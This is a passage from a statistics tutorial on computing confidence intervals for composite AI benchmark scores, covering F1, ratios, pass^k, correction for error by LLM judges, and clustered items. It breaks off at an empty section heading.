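The harmonic mean slightly enlarges the weak component's error when carrying it into the composite. Choosing a formula that penalizes weakness therefore makes the error bar depend mostly on how well the weakest component was measured. The geometric mean has no finite slope at a score of zero, so the delta method can't give an error bar for a composite of 0 like the one Pal reported for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

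Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to *ATLAS*, a large benchmark that tests how well language models use very long inputs. It has 6,438 items in three categories, and its headline score is the harmonic mean of the category scores. Each category score is a weighted average of simpler scores, so its variance follows from the rule for weighted sums. To get the variance of the headline score, Huang and colleagues used the slopes of the harmonic mean and set the covariances between categories to zero because the categories share no items. The resulting 95% intervals were typically one or two points on a scale of 100.

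They checked these intervals by simulating 100,000 sets of category scores for each model and calculating the harmonic mean of each set. The delta-method intervals were between 0.998 and 1.004 times as wide as the simulated ones, which is good evidence that the tangent fits the harmonic mean closely over such small errors. However, the simulation drew category scores independently from normal distributions, so it couldn't reveal a problem with either assumption.

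Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic or geometric mean barely changed the ranking of the 26 models (rank correlations were at least 0.995). In a benchmark like this one, designers can therefore choose an average based on what it penalizes and how precisely they can measure it.

#### F1

F1 is a score for a classifier, such as a monitor that flags harmful replies. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the monitor flags.

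Suppose a monitor flags 50 replies, of which 40 are harmful, and misses another 10 harmful replies. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80, and the slope of F1 with respect to each of precision and recall is 0.5. If the errors in precision and recall were independent, the standard error of F1 would be 0.040. But both measures count the same 40 correct detections, so their errors have a correlation of 0.2, which raises the standard error to 0.044.

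Takahashi and colleagues do not need to estimate this correlation separately. They apply the delta method to the cell counts in the table of predicted against true classes, whose covariances follow from the multinomial distribution. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used their method for models that select research abstracts because precision and recall are correlated.

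With several classes, the averaging method can matter more than the correlation. In an example from Takahashi and colleagues with 100 cases and three classes, the micro-averaged F1 (here equal to the share of cases classified correctly) is 0.87, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.94. The macro-averaged F1, which gives each class equal weight, is 0.69, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.82. Its interval is almost twice as wide because the rarest class has only seven cases but counts for a third of the score.

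F1 is even harder to measure when harms are rare. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) built a small test of whether language models can spot money laundering among a million simulated transactions. They kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and about 2,500 legitimate ones, including all of the few hundred that looked suspicious, then weighted the sample to represent the full set. Each of the other legitimate transactions in the sample represents about 470 others on average. One false alarm among these therefore adds about 470 to the estimated total, compared with at most 1,251 correct detections. In trials with conventional classifiers, the F1 estimates were typically within 2.6 points of the true value, but the deliberately cautious intervals were 27 to 55 points wide.

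#### Products and ratios

For products and ratios, it is simplest to work with relative errors, meaning each standard error divided by its score. The squared relative error of a product of two scores is

(SE_a/a)² + (SE_b/b)² + 2 Cov(a, b)/(ab),

and for the ratio a/b the last term has a minus sign. A positive covariance widens the interval for a product and narrows the interval for a ratio.

In the earlier example, a model scored 0.80 for completion and 0.85 for safety on 100 agent tasks, with a covariance of −0.0003 between the two scores. Their product is 0.68, with a standard error of 0.040 when the covariance is included. Assuming independence would give a standard error of 0.044 and make the interval about 12% too wide.

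That error bar applies to the product of the two scores, not to the 65% of tasks that the model completes safely. To measure that share instead, testers can count the tasks that pass both tests and use the ordinary formula for the standard error of a mean.

MLCommons bases its grades on such a ratio. Suppose the tested system and the reference system answer the same 2,000 prompts, and the tested system commits 58 violations and the reference 40. The ratio is 1.45, just inside the "Good" grade, which ends at 1.5. If the errors were independent, the standard error would be 0.29 and the interval would run from 0.87 to 2.03. If both systems fail on 25 of the same prompts, the standard error falls to 0.21 and the interval runs from 1.04 to 1.86. Using the same prompts for both systems narrows the interval, but it still extends well into the next grade.

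Deng and colleagues found good coverage for ratios with small samples, but this gives little reassurance here because their pass/fail simulation used rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The reference system in this example fails on 2% of prompts, so a chance shortage of failures in the denominator can greatly inflate the ratio.

#### Several successes in a row

An agent that completes 80% of tasks safely may still be unreliable over a series of tasks. The chance that it safely completes all of k randomly chosen tasks is p^k, and the relative error of p^k is k times the relative error of p. With k = 5 and the 60-task estimate of p = 0.80, p^k is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.106. The interval runs from 0.12 to 0.54, which is too wide to be of much use.

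A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds k times in a row on the same task, averaged over tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that raising the overall pass rate to the power k generally gives a different number. Among the agent tasks that the testers ran twice, for example, the model passed both attempts on 42, one on 12 and neither on 6.

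| What the number estimates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two different tasks | 0.80² | 0.64 |
| Success twice on the same task | 42/60 | 0.70 |
| The same, from squared pass rates | (42 × 1² + 12 × 0.5²)/60 | 0.75 |

The gap between 0.64 and 0.70 is real because some tasks are easier than others, so a model that has passed a task once is more likely to pass it again. For two attempts, the gap equals the variance in pass rates between tasks, which is the same 0.06 found earlier when separating the effects of item choice and answer randomness.

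The 0.75 is an overestimate. Milletarì and Kundu explain that chance variation in a task's observed pass rate raises the average of that rate's powers, because the power function curves upwards. The unbiased method calculates the share of all sets of k attempts at a task in which every attempt succeeded. With two attempts and k = 2, there is only one set, so each task scores 1 or 0.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which describes a benchmark of business tasks with 20 attempts each, still reports the average of powers. Its reason is that the unbiased estimate for a task is zero whenever the agent has fewer than k successes. These zeros are a drawback when judging a single task, but they help keep the average over many tasks unbiased.

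The unbiased version, 0.70, is an ordinary mean of 60 task scores, so we can calculate its standard error without the delta method, as √(0.70 × 0.30/60) = 0.059.

### When the scale is random too

Some composites, like Pal's, rescale each component before combining them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

y = (x − low)/(high − low).

If the designers fix both ends of the scale in advance, for example at the random-guessing score and a perfect score, rescaling only multiplies the standard error by 1/(high − low). But Pal took the ends from the worst and best of the twelve models. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated theirs from the lowest and highest scores in bootstrap samples. Ends set in either of these ways have sampling error, so the scale is random too.

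The delta method can partly account for this by treating the ends as two more components, with slopes of −(1 − y)/(high − low) for the low end and −y/(high − low) for the high end. Suppose a model scores 0.90, the worst model 0.70 and the best 0.95, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. The rescaled score is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.08 if the ends are treated as fixed and 0.10 if their errors are included. When all the models answer the same items, the calculation must also include the covariances between their scores.

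This correction still assumes that the same models would be best and worst in a new evaluation. When two models are nearly tied for first, a few items can decide which one sets the top of the scale. The top model also scores exactly 1 on every repetition in which it stays on top, so its rescaled score appears to have no error, no matter how few items the test had. Fixing the ends of the scale in advance avoids both problems.

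### The cost of assuming independent components

The easiest way to calculate a composite's error bar is to ignore the covariances. Longjohn and colleagues note that ignoring them underestimates the variance of a weighted average when its components' errors are positively correlated. Sokolov and colleagues derived a formula for the size of the mistake in any differentiable composite.

It uses the products in the fourth column of the running example's table, slope times standard error, which they call exposures, eₖ. If ρₖₗ is the correlation between the errors of components k and l, the variance of the composite is

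dᵀ V d = Σ eₖ² + 2 Σ eₖeₗρₖₗ,

where the second sum covers each pair once. Assuming independence keeps only the first sum. Let R be the width of the correct interval divided by the width under independence. Dividing the full variance by the first sum gives

R² = 1 + (p_eff − 1) × ρ̄.

Here ρ̄ is the average correlation, with each pair weighted by the product of its exposures. The effective number of components, p_eff, is (Σ eₖ)²/Σ eₖ². It equals the actual number when all the exposures are equal and approaches 1 when a single component dominates. (For a score equal to the lowest component, it is exactly 1 except at ties.)

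In the running example, p_eff is 2.3. If a software change by the provider gave the three errors an average correlation of 0.2, R² would be 1.25. The standard error would rise from 0.021 to 0.024, and the interval would run from 0.835 to 0.927.

By the same formula, ignoring the correlations among three components with no negative slopes makes the interval at most 5% too narrow if no correlation exceeds 0.054, and at most 10% too narrow if none exceeds 0.117. Few suites that score the same answers for several qualities are likely to stay within these limits.

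#### A compliance score for credit models

Sokolov and colleagues applied the formula to two models that predict whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk, a logistic regression and a random forest. The compliance score has three components, all based on how the model ranks applicants:

- accuracy, meaning how well the predicted ranking matches the actual outcomes;
- explainability, meaning how much the predictions depend on the input features, tested by removing features;
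- robustness, meaning how stable the predictions are when the inputs are disturbed.

Each of the three components is a curve measured at 21 levels of severity, such as the number of features removed. To compute the score, the researchers take one point from each curve and average the three values. They do this for every possible combination of points, then average the results. They tried four ways of combining the three values, including the arithmetic and geometric means.

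All three components come from the same 300 test applicants, so the researchers estimated the covariances from 2,000 bootstrap redraws of whole rows, which they call the paired bootstrap. They used the resulting covariance matrix in the delta method and compared the interval widths with those taken directly from the bootstrap. The widths differed by at most 3.1% across the eight combinations of model and formula. This agreement supports the tangent approximation, but it does not show whether the applicants were a representative sample, because both methods relied on redraws of the same 300 rows.

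Ignoring the covariances had little effect on these eight intervals, making them at most 3.1% too wide or 1.3% too narrow, and the effect was usually the opposite of the one Longjohn and colleagues warn about. When the robustness test swapped extreme values of each feature between applicants, the errors in explainability and robustness were negatively correlated, at −0.14 for the logistic regression and −0.31 for the random forest. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs instead, the correlations were positive, at 0.54 and 0.47. The choice of robustness test can therefore determine whether ignoring the covariances makes the interval too wide or too narrow.

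The pair of components with the highest correlation does not necessarily contribute most to the composite score's error, because covariance also depends on the components' standard errors. In a simpler version of the score for the logistic regression, the correlation was 0.43 between explainability and robustness and 0.13 between accuracy and robustness. But the standard error of accuracy was about 30 times that of explainability, so accuracy's covariance with robustness was about nine times explainability's.

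#### Products of two stages

Assuming independence caused the largest error when two scores were multiplied. Sokolov and colleagues treated the two credit models as successive agents in a chain, with scores of 0.913 and 0.906 and a product of 0.827. Both scores came from the same 300 applicants, and their errors had a correlation of 0.71. The correct interval for the product ran from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gave 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. Calculating by hand with the formula for R gives almost the same answer. The two exposures are nearly equal, so p_eff is about 2 and R² is about 1.71. The interval under independence is therefore 1/√1.71 = 0.76 times as wide as it should be.

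They also simulated an agent pipeline with two checks, one that authorises an action and one that verifies it afterwards. Neither check had access to the other's verdict, but both used some of the same evidence. They simulated 1,000 episodes, about half of them with faults, and scored a predictive model for each check on 300 of the 1,000 episodes. The errors in the two scores had a correlation of 0.31, so assuming independence made the interval for their product 11.0% too narrow.

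Ignoring the correlations within each check caused an even larger error, making the interval for a single check 12% to 20% too narrow, depending on the check and the type of model. Testers who calculate the covariance between stages but treat the components inside each stage as independent may therefore correct only the smaller error.

None of these experiments used a language-model benchmark. The credit study used two conventional predictive models, and the agent pipeline was a simulation in which similar models classified the episodes. The formula for R is algebra and applies to any suite, but the correlations in it must be estimated from the suite's own data. The correlation of 0.71 came from two models trained on the same data and tested on the same 300 cases. Suites with separate items for each component, such as the running example, should have much lower correlations, while suites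 that grade each transcript for several qualities could have strong ones, positive or negative.

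## Adding the error of the grader

So far, every answer in the running example has received the correct grade. In practice, the grader is usually a judge, a language model or classifier that marks another model's answers, and it makes mistakes. These mistakes cause two problems that adding test items doesn't reduce. They shift the component score, because wrong grades in one direction rarely cancel wrong grades in the other. They also add uncertainty, because testers estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of answers that people have also graded.

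Suppose a judge flags 10% of 1,000 answers as unsafe. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points and an interval from 8.1% to 11.9%. The testers then check the judge against 200 human-graded answers. It flags 85 of the 100 unsafe answers and correctly passes 95 of the 100 safe ones. With these error rates, the best estimate of the true unsafe rate is 6.25%, well below that interval, and its standard error is 2.8 points.

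### Correcting the rate

Let θ be the true share of unsafe answers, q₁ the judge's accuracy on unsafe answers (0.85 here) and q₀ its accuracy on safe ones (0.95). The share p that the judge flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

In the example, about 53 of the 100 flags are correct and 47 are false alarms. Safe answers outnumber unsafe ones by 15 to 1, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces almost as many false flags as correct ones.

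Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate, θ. The raw rate is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 25% in this example, and too low when θ is above that. The same judge can therefore make a safe model look worse than it is and a dangerous one look better.

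The correction treats human grades as the truth, so if people disagree about what counts as unsafe, the testers first need a rule for settling those cases.

### The standard error of the corrected rate

The corrected rate is a formula with three estimated inputs, so the delta method applies. Write J for q₀ + q₁ − 1. The slopes are 1/J for p, (1 − θ)/J for q₀ and −θ/J for q₁. If n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and people graded m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe answers separately, the three errors are independent and

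Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

| Estimated quantity | Term inside the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 = 0.000090 | 18% |
| Accuracy on safe answers | 0.9375² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 = 0.000417 | 81% |
| Accuracy on unsafe answers | 0.0625² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 100 = 0.000005 | 1% |

Dividing the total by 0.80² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and so an interval from 0.7% to 11.8%. Unlimited test answers would remove only the first row's contribution, and the standard error would still be 2.6 points.

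Any further reduction in the standard error has to come from human labels, mainly on safe answers, where an error in the judge's estimated accuracy matters most. Lee and colleagues suggest setting the ratio of safe to unsafe labels, m₀/m₁, to about (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)), which is 5.2 here. Splitting the same 200 labels into 168 safe and 32 unsafe answers would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points.

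They also tested the intervals in a simulation with 1,000 test answers, 200 human labels, and a judge with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9. Intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few rates where the bias was small. Intervals based on the corrected rate, with a small adjustment for limited samples, contained it close to 95% of the time at every rate tested.

### When the judge is little better than chance

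A judge that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often gives no information about the true rate. Then q₀ + q₁ = 1, so J is zero and the correction divides by zero. The standard error grows quickly as J approaches zero. The table assumes a true unsafe rate of 6.25%, 1,000 test answers and 100 human labels of each kind.

| Accuracy on safe answers | Accuracy on unsafe answers | J | Share flagged | Standard error of corrected rate |
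|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 10% | 2.8 points |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 19% | 6.0 points |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 28% | 10.8 points |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 36% | 23.7 points |

Real safety judges can fall in the lower half of this table. The group of judges used in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and flags 37.9% of safe ones, so its J is about 0.46. MLCommons tuned the group to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to produce more false alarms. It warns against treating the benchmark's unsafe rates as precise estimates and instead compares each system with a fixed reference that the same judges grade.

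Comparing two systems removes only part of the judges' error. If the systems truly give unsafe answers 20% and 10% of the time, judges with these error rates would flag about 47% and 42% of their answers. The difference between the systems would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than 5, and the ratio from 2 to 1.1.

The correction also fails when a judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions. With p = 0, the formula gives an unsafe rate of zero or below. Only human labels can show whether such a batch is clean or the judge missed its failures.

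### Making better use of human labels

Human labels can also measure the unsafe rate directly. If people grade 200 randomly chosen answers from the tested model, the standard error is √(0.0625 × 0.9375/200), or 1.7 points. That is smaller than the 2.8 points we get when we use 200 labels to correct the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate would be more precise than human grading alone. At a true rate of 6.25%, the corrected rate from a judge with 95% accuracy on both kinds of answer would only match the precision of human grading alone, even with unlimited test answers. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough to do better than human grading. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they describe as an easier task.

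Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of evidence. It starts from the unsafe rate in the human-graded sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates in the large set and in that sample:

θ̂ = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in large set − judge's rate in sample).

If the judge flags fewer answers in the sample than in the large set, the sample was probably safer than average, and the adjustment raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's grades track the human ones. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the result stays close to the estimate from human grades alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this approach has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if people label a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

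| Method, with 1,000 judge-graded answers where it uses them | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels of each kind | 2.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 labels drawn at random | 2.3 points |
| Human grades only, 200 drawn at random | 1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ, same 200 labels | 1.4 points |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

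N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)],

where N_lab is the number of human labels, N the total number of answers, and ρ the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is about 0.42, so the 200 labels are worth about 306. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below 0.2. By this standard, the MLCommons jailbreak judges would add little to human labels for estimating an absolute rate. Their published error rates imply a ρ² of at most about 0.22, whatever the true unsafe rate.

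Rogan–Gladen still has one advantage: the human-labelled answers don't need to have the same unsafe rate as the test set. Testers can therefore collect extra unsafe answers, or reuse human labels of an earlier model's answers. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased when the human-graded set and the test set had different true rates, whereas prediction-powered inference became biased.

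### Does the judge's accuracy carry over?

Reusing labels is safe only if the judge is equally accurate on the new answers. Suppose its false-alarm rate is 5% on the old model's answers but 8% on the new model's. With a true unsafe rate of 6.25%, the corrected rate would be about 9.8%. Labelling more of the old model's answers would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove this error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this bias. If Δq₀ and Δq₁ are the judge's accuracies on the new model's answers minus those on the old model's, and J comes from the old model, then

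bias = [θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J.

A weak judge is therefore doubly risky, since a low J magnifies both the random error and any change in accuracy.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The judge assessed each model's reasoning without seeing its final answer. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with labels from Qwen alone increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Prediction-powered inference with labels from both models correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

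*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of safety judges also varied with the attack, the model under attack and the category of harm. One pair of error rates may therefore not fit every component of a safety suite, or even every category within a component.

Testers can check this by having people grade some answers from each model and component, but small samples will reveal only large differences. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two conditions had an interval from −0.146 to +0.197, with 48 human-graded answers per condition. Some studies don't make this check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and its final intervals included the uncertainty in both of GPT-5.4's error rates. But none of the human-graded pairs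 consisted of two human-written comments. The study assumes that the error rates apply to those pairs too, which it calls plausible but untested.

### Components that share a judge

The running example set the covariances between components to zero because their items don't overlap. That no longer works if the testers correct two components with the same estimates of q₀ and q₁. If they overestimate the judge's accuracy on safe answers, for example, both corrected unsafe rates come out too high. For components A and B with separate items, the covariance is

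Cov(θ̂_A, θ̂_B) ≈ [ (1 − θ_A)(1 − θ_B) q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ_Aθ_B q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J².

Suppose two rates are corrected as in the earlier case, each with its own 1,000 answers but with the same estimates of the judge's accuracy. Each corrected rate has a variance of 0.00080, of which 0.00066 comes from the shared estimates. The correlation between their errors is 0.00066/0.00080, or about 0.82. Adding test answers raises the correlation towards 1, because more answers reduce only the independent error.

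For a composite that averages the two rates, the standard error is 2.7 points, barely below the 2.8 for either rate alone. Assuming the two errors are independent would give 2.0 points and an interval 26% too narrow. The difference between the rates has a standard error of 1.7 points, rather than the 4.0 that independence would give, because most of the shared error cancels. This cancellation is useful when comparing two models, provided the judge is equally accurate on both.

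The correlation can also be negative. If a judge labels refusals, overestimating the share of refusals it detects lowers the corrected refusal rate on harmful requests but raises the corrected answer rate on harmless ones.

With several components, the easiest method is to add q₀ and q₁ to the estimates in the covariance matrix. Each gets its own variance and a single slope, which sums its effects on the composite through every component that uses the judge. dᵀVd then includes the correlations.

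### The running example with a judge

Suppose a judge grades the 60 agent tasks in the running example, and the grades for the other two components are error-free. The judge's accuracy is q₁ on tasks that the model completed safely and q₀ on the rest. On 200 human-graded transcripts from earlier models, 100 of each kind, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.80.

The corrected score is (0.80 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75 = 0.80, the same as the raw score, because the two kinds of mistake cancel at this rate. The standard error still rises from 0.052 to 0.073. For the composite of 0.881, the standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.029, and the interval widens from 0.840–0.922 to 0.825–0.937.

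Having people grade all 60 transcripts would take fewer labels than checking the judge took, and would bring the standard error back to 0.021. Using a judge is worth the added error only when there are far more answers than people can grade.

### One judge or several?

Many evaluations have no human labels, and testers choose a judge and write its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much those choices matter on the AILuminate safety benchmark. Messing used 141 items, each a prompt and a response from one of four models. Three judges graded every item under several wordings of the instructions. He estimated how much each factor contributed to the variance of the average safety score.

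| Contribution | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others | 43.8% |
| Items differ within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wording affects some judges more than others | 12.4% |
| Wording affects all judges alike | under 0.5% |

About 94% of the items were safe, so most of the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline responses. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight repetitions with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as using one judge and one wording. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, but the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance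 when he left out any one judge.

An ordinary error bar from one judge omits the variation between judges and wordings, and it becomes less trustworthy as the test grows. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena comparisons, treating the average over all his judges and wordings as the true value. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained that value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

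These results are about whether judges agree with each other, not whether they are correct. Three judges that all miss the same kind of harm will agree on the wrong rate, and averaging them won't fix it. Correcting with human labels addresses both disagreement and shared error, because every corrected judge estimates the same human-defined rate.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied a related limit on ranking AI systems. A judge that is equally strict with every system doesn't change their order, but one that favours particular systems does. Let V_s be the variance of the real differences between systems, and V_sj the variance caused by judges' favouring particular systems. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores approaches

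V_s / (V_s + V_sj).

A reliability of 1 would mean the judge's scores reflect only real differences, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. Using more judges reduces the error from V_sj, but adding items doesn't, so more items can't raise this ceiling on reliability.

Anand estimated the ceilings from 350,000 judgments, on a scale from 0 to 5, across four sets of general, non-safety prompts. With nine judges to choose from, including a deliberately weak one, the ceilings ranged from 0.60 to 0.79. With only the six current models, they ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. On the conversation tasks in MT-Bench, graded with the benchmark's own instructions, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 30 items with two judges or 77 with one. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items, because the ceiling was 0.798.

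Changing the task can help more than adding judges. On the same MT-Bench prompts, replacing a generic grading guide with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this test covered only 11 systems. In these pairwise comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to run both orders.

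The reliability ceiling applies to rankings. Whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold also depends on the judge's overall strictness. This strictness was the largest contribution in Messing's study and does not affect Anand's ceiling.

### High agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often justify a judge by showing that it agrees closely with people, and then run significance tests on its raw grades. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

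A judge can have a high kappa and still produce a false difference between two models. Suppose models A and B both give unsafe answers 10% of the time. The judge catches every unsafe answer but wrongly flags 1% of A's safe answers and 4% of B's. Its kappa across all the answers is 0.89, yet it will flag about 10.9% of A's answers and 13.6% of B's. With 2,000 answers from each model, that gap is 2.6 standard errors, which is large enough to be significant in an ordinary test.

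Arawjo simulated many such biases. On rating scales, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge makes little random error. For pass/fail grades, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false-positive rate was still about 37% instead of the intended 5%.

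He also reproduced the problem with real grades for 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six judges had a kappa of 0.66 against human graders. A test on the raw scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Arawjo then ran a test based on prediction-powered inference 300 times, each time using human labels for 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. It reported a difference in 5% of the runs.

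## Allowing for related items

The standard errors so far assume that items are unrelated, but designers often write items in groups, such as ten wordings of one harmful request, five questions about one passage or several agent tasks in one simulated office. A group's source is the request, passage or office that its items share. A model that misreads the passage will probably get several of the five questions wrong, so the fifth answer adds less information than the first.

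In the extreme case, a model passes either all the variants of a question or none of them. A test with 10 variants of each of 10 questions then gives no more information than the 10 questions alone. The simple formula would still divide the variance by 100 instead of 10, which would make the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

### The design effect

Most tests fall between this extreme and complete independence. In this section, ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the score variance that lies between sources rather than within them. It is also the correlation between the scores of two items from the same source.

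Suppose a test has G sources with m items each, so that n = Gm, and each score has variance σ². The sum of the m scores from one source has variance mσ² from the items themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ways of pairing one item with another. Adding up the G independent sources and dividing by n² gives

Var(s̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective number of items, the number of unrelated items that would give the same precision. The interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a design effect of 1.5 makes the interval about 22% wider.

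For 100 items, ten from each of 10 sources:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

Writing more variants of the same questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of items can never exceed G/ρ. With 10 sources and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 33.

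Developers rarely publish how strongly their test results are related, which a reader would need for this calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) looked at nine public safety disclosures for frontier models and found none that reported it.

### The clustered standard error

Testers can also allow for related items without estimating ρ. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the simple variance for every pair of items from the same source:

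SE_clustered = √( SE² + Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) / n² ).

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different items that share a source. If these items tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

There is a quicker way to get almost the same number. For each source, add up the deviations of its scores from the overall mean and call the total D. Then

SE_clustered = √(ΣD²) / n.

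Suppose the 60 agent tasks in the running example come from 12 environments, with five tasks in each. The overall score is 0.80, so the model would pass four of the five tasks in a typical environment.

| Environments | Passes out of 5 in each | D | Contribution to ΣD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | +1 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 12 |

The total is 20, so the clustered standard error is √20/60 = 0.075, compared with 0.052 from the simple formula. Statistical software usually multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), here 12/11, for the same reason that the simple formula divides by n − 1. This raises the standard error to 0.078.

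The same counts give an estimate of ρ. The mean square between environments is B = ΣD²/[m(G − 1)] = 20/55 = 0.364. The squared deviations of all 60 scores add up to 9.6, of which ΣD²/m = 4 lies between environments, so the mean square within environments is W = (9.6 − 4)/(60 − 12) = 0.117. Then

ρ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W) = 0.30.

The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error is 0.052 × √2.2 = 0.077, close to the result from the clustered formula. The design effect is useful for planning because it requires only ρ and m. The clustered formula is safer for analysing results because it also works when sources differ in size or in how strongly their items are related.

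### From the component to the composite

Either version simply replaces the agent tasks' entry in the covariance matrix. Multiplying the simple variance of 0.00267 by 2.2 gives 0.00587, and the gradient stays the same. With error-free grading, the running example changes as follows:

| | 60 unrelated tasks | 12 environments, 5 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of agent tasks | 60 | 27 |
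| Standard error of the agent score | 0.052 | 0.077 |
| Standard error of the composite | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 95% interval for the composite | 0.840 to 0.922 | 0.823 to 0.939 |
| Agent tasks' share of the variance | 81% | 90% |

The composite is still 0.881, but its margin over the required 0.85 has shrunk from about 1.5 standard errors to about one.

Two components can also share sources without sharing any items, for example if the designers write a harmful and a harmless request from each template. The covariance of their means is then the sum, over all sources, of the product of the two components' D values, divided by n_A × n_B.

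The clustered formula is a case of the delta method. A mean score is the total points scored divided by the number of items, and when sources differ in size, both numbers depend on which sources the testers drew. Applying the delta method to this ratio gives √(ΣD²)/n. *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator* (2021) shows that the two approaches also agree for experiments that randomize whole groups.

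### How much it matters on real benchmarks

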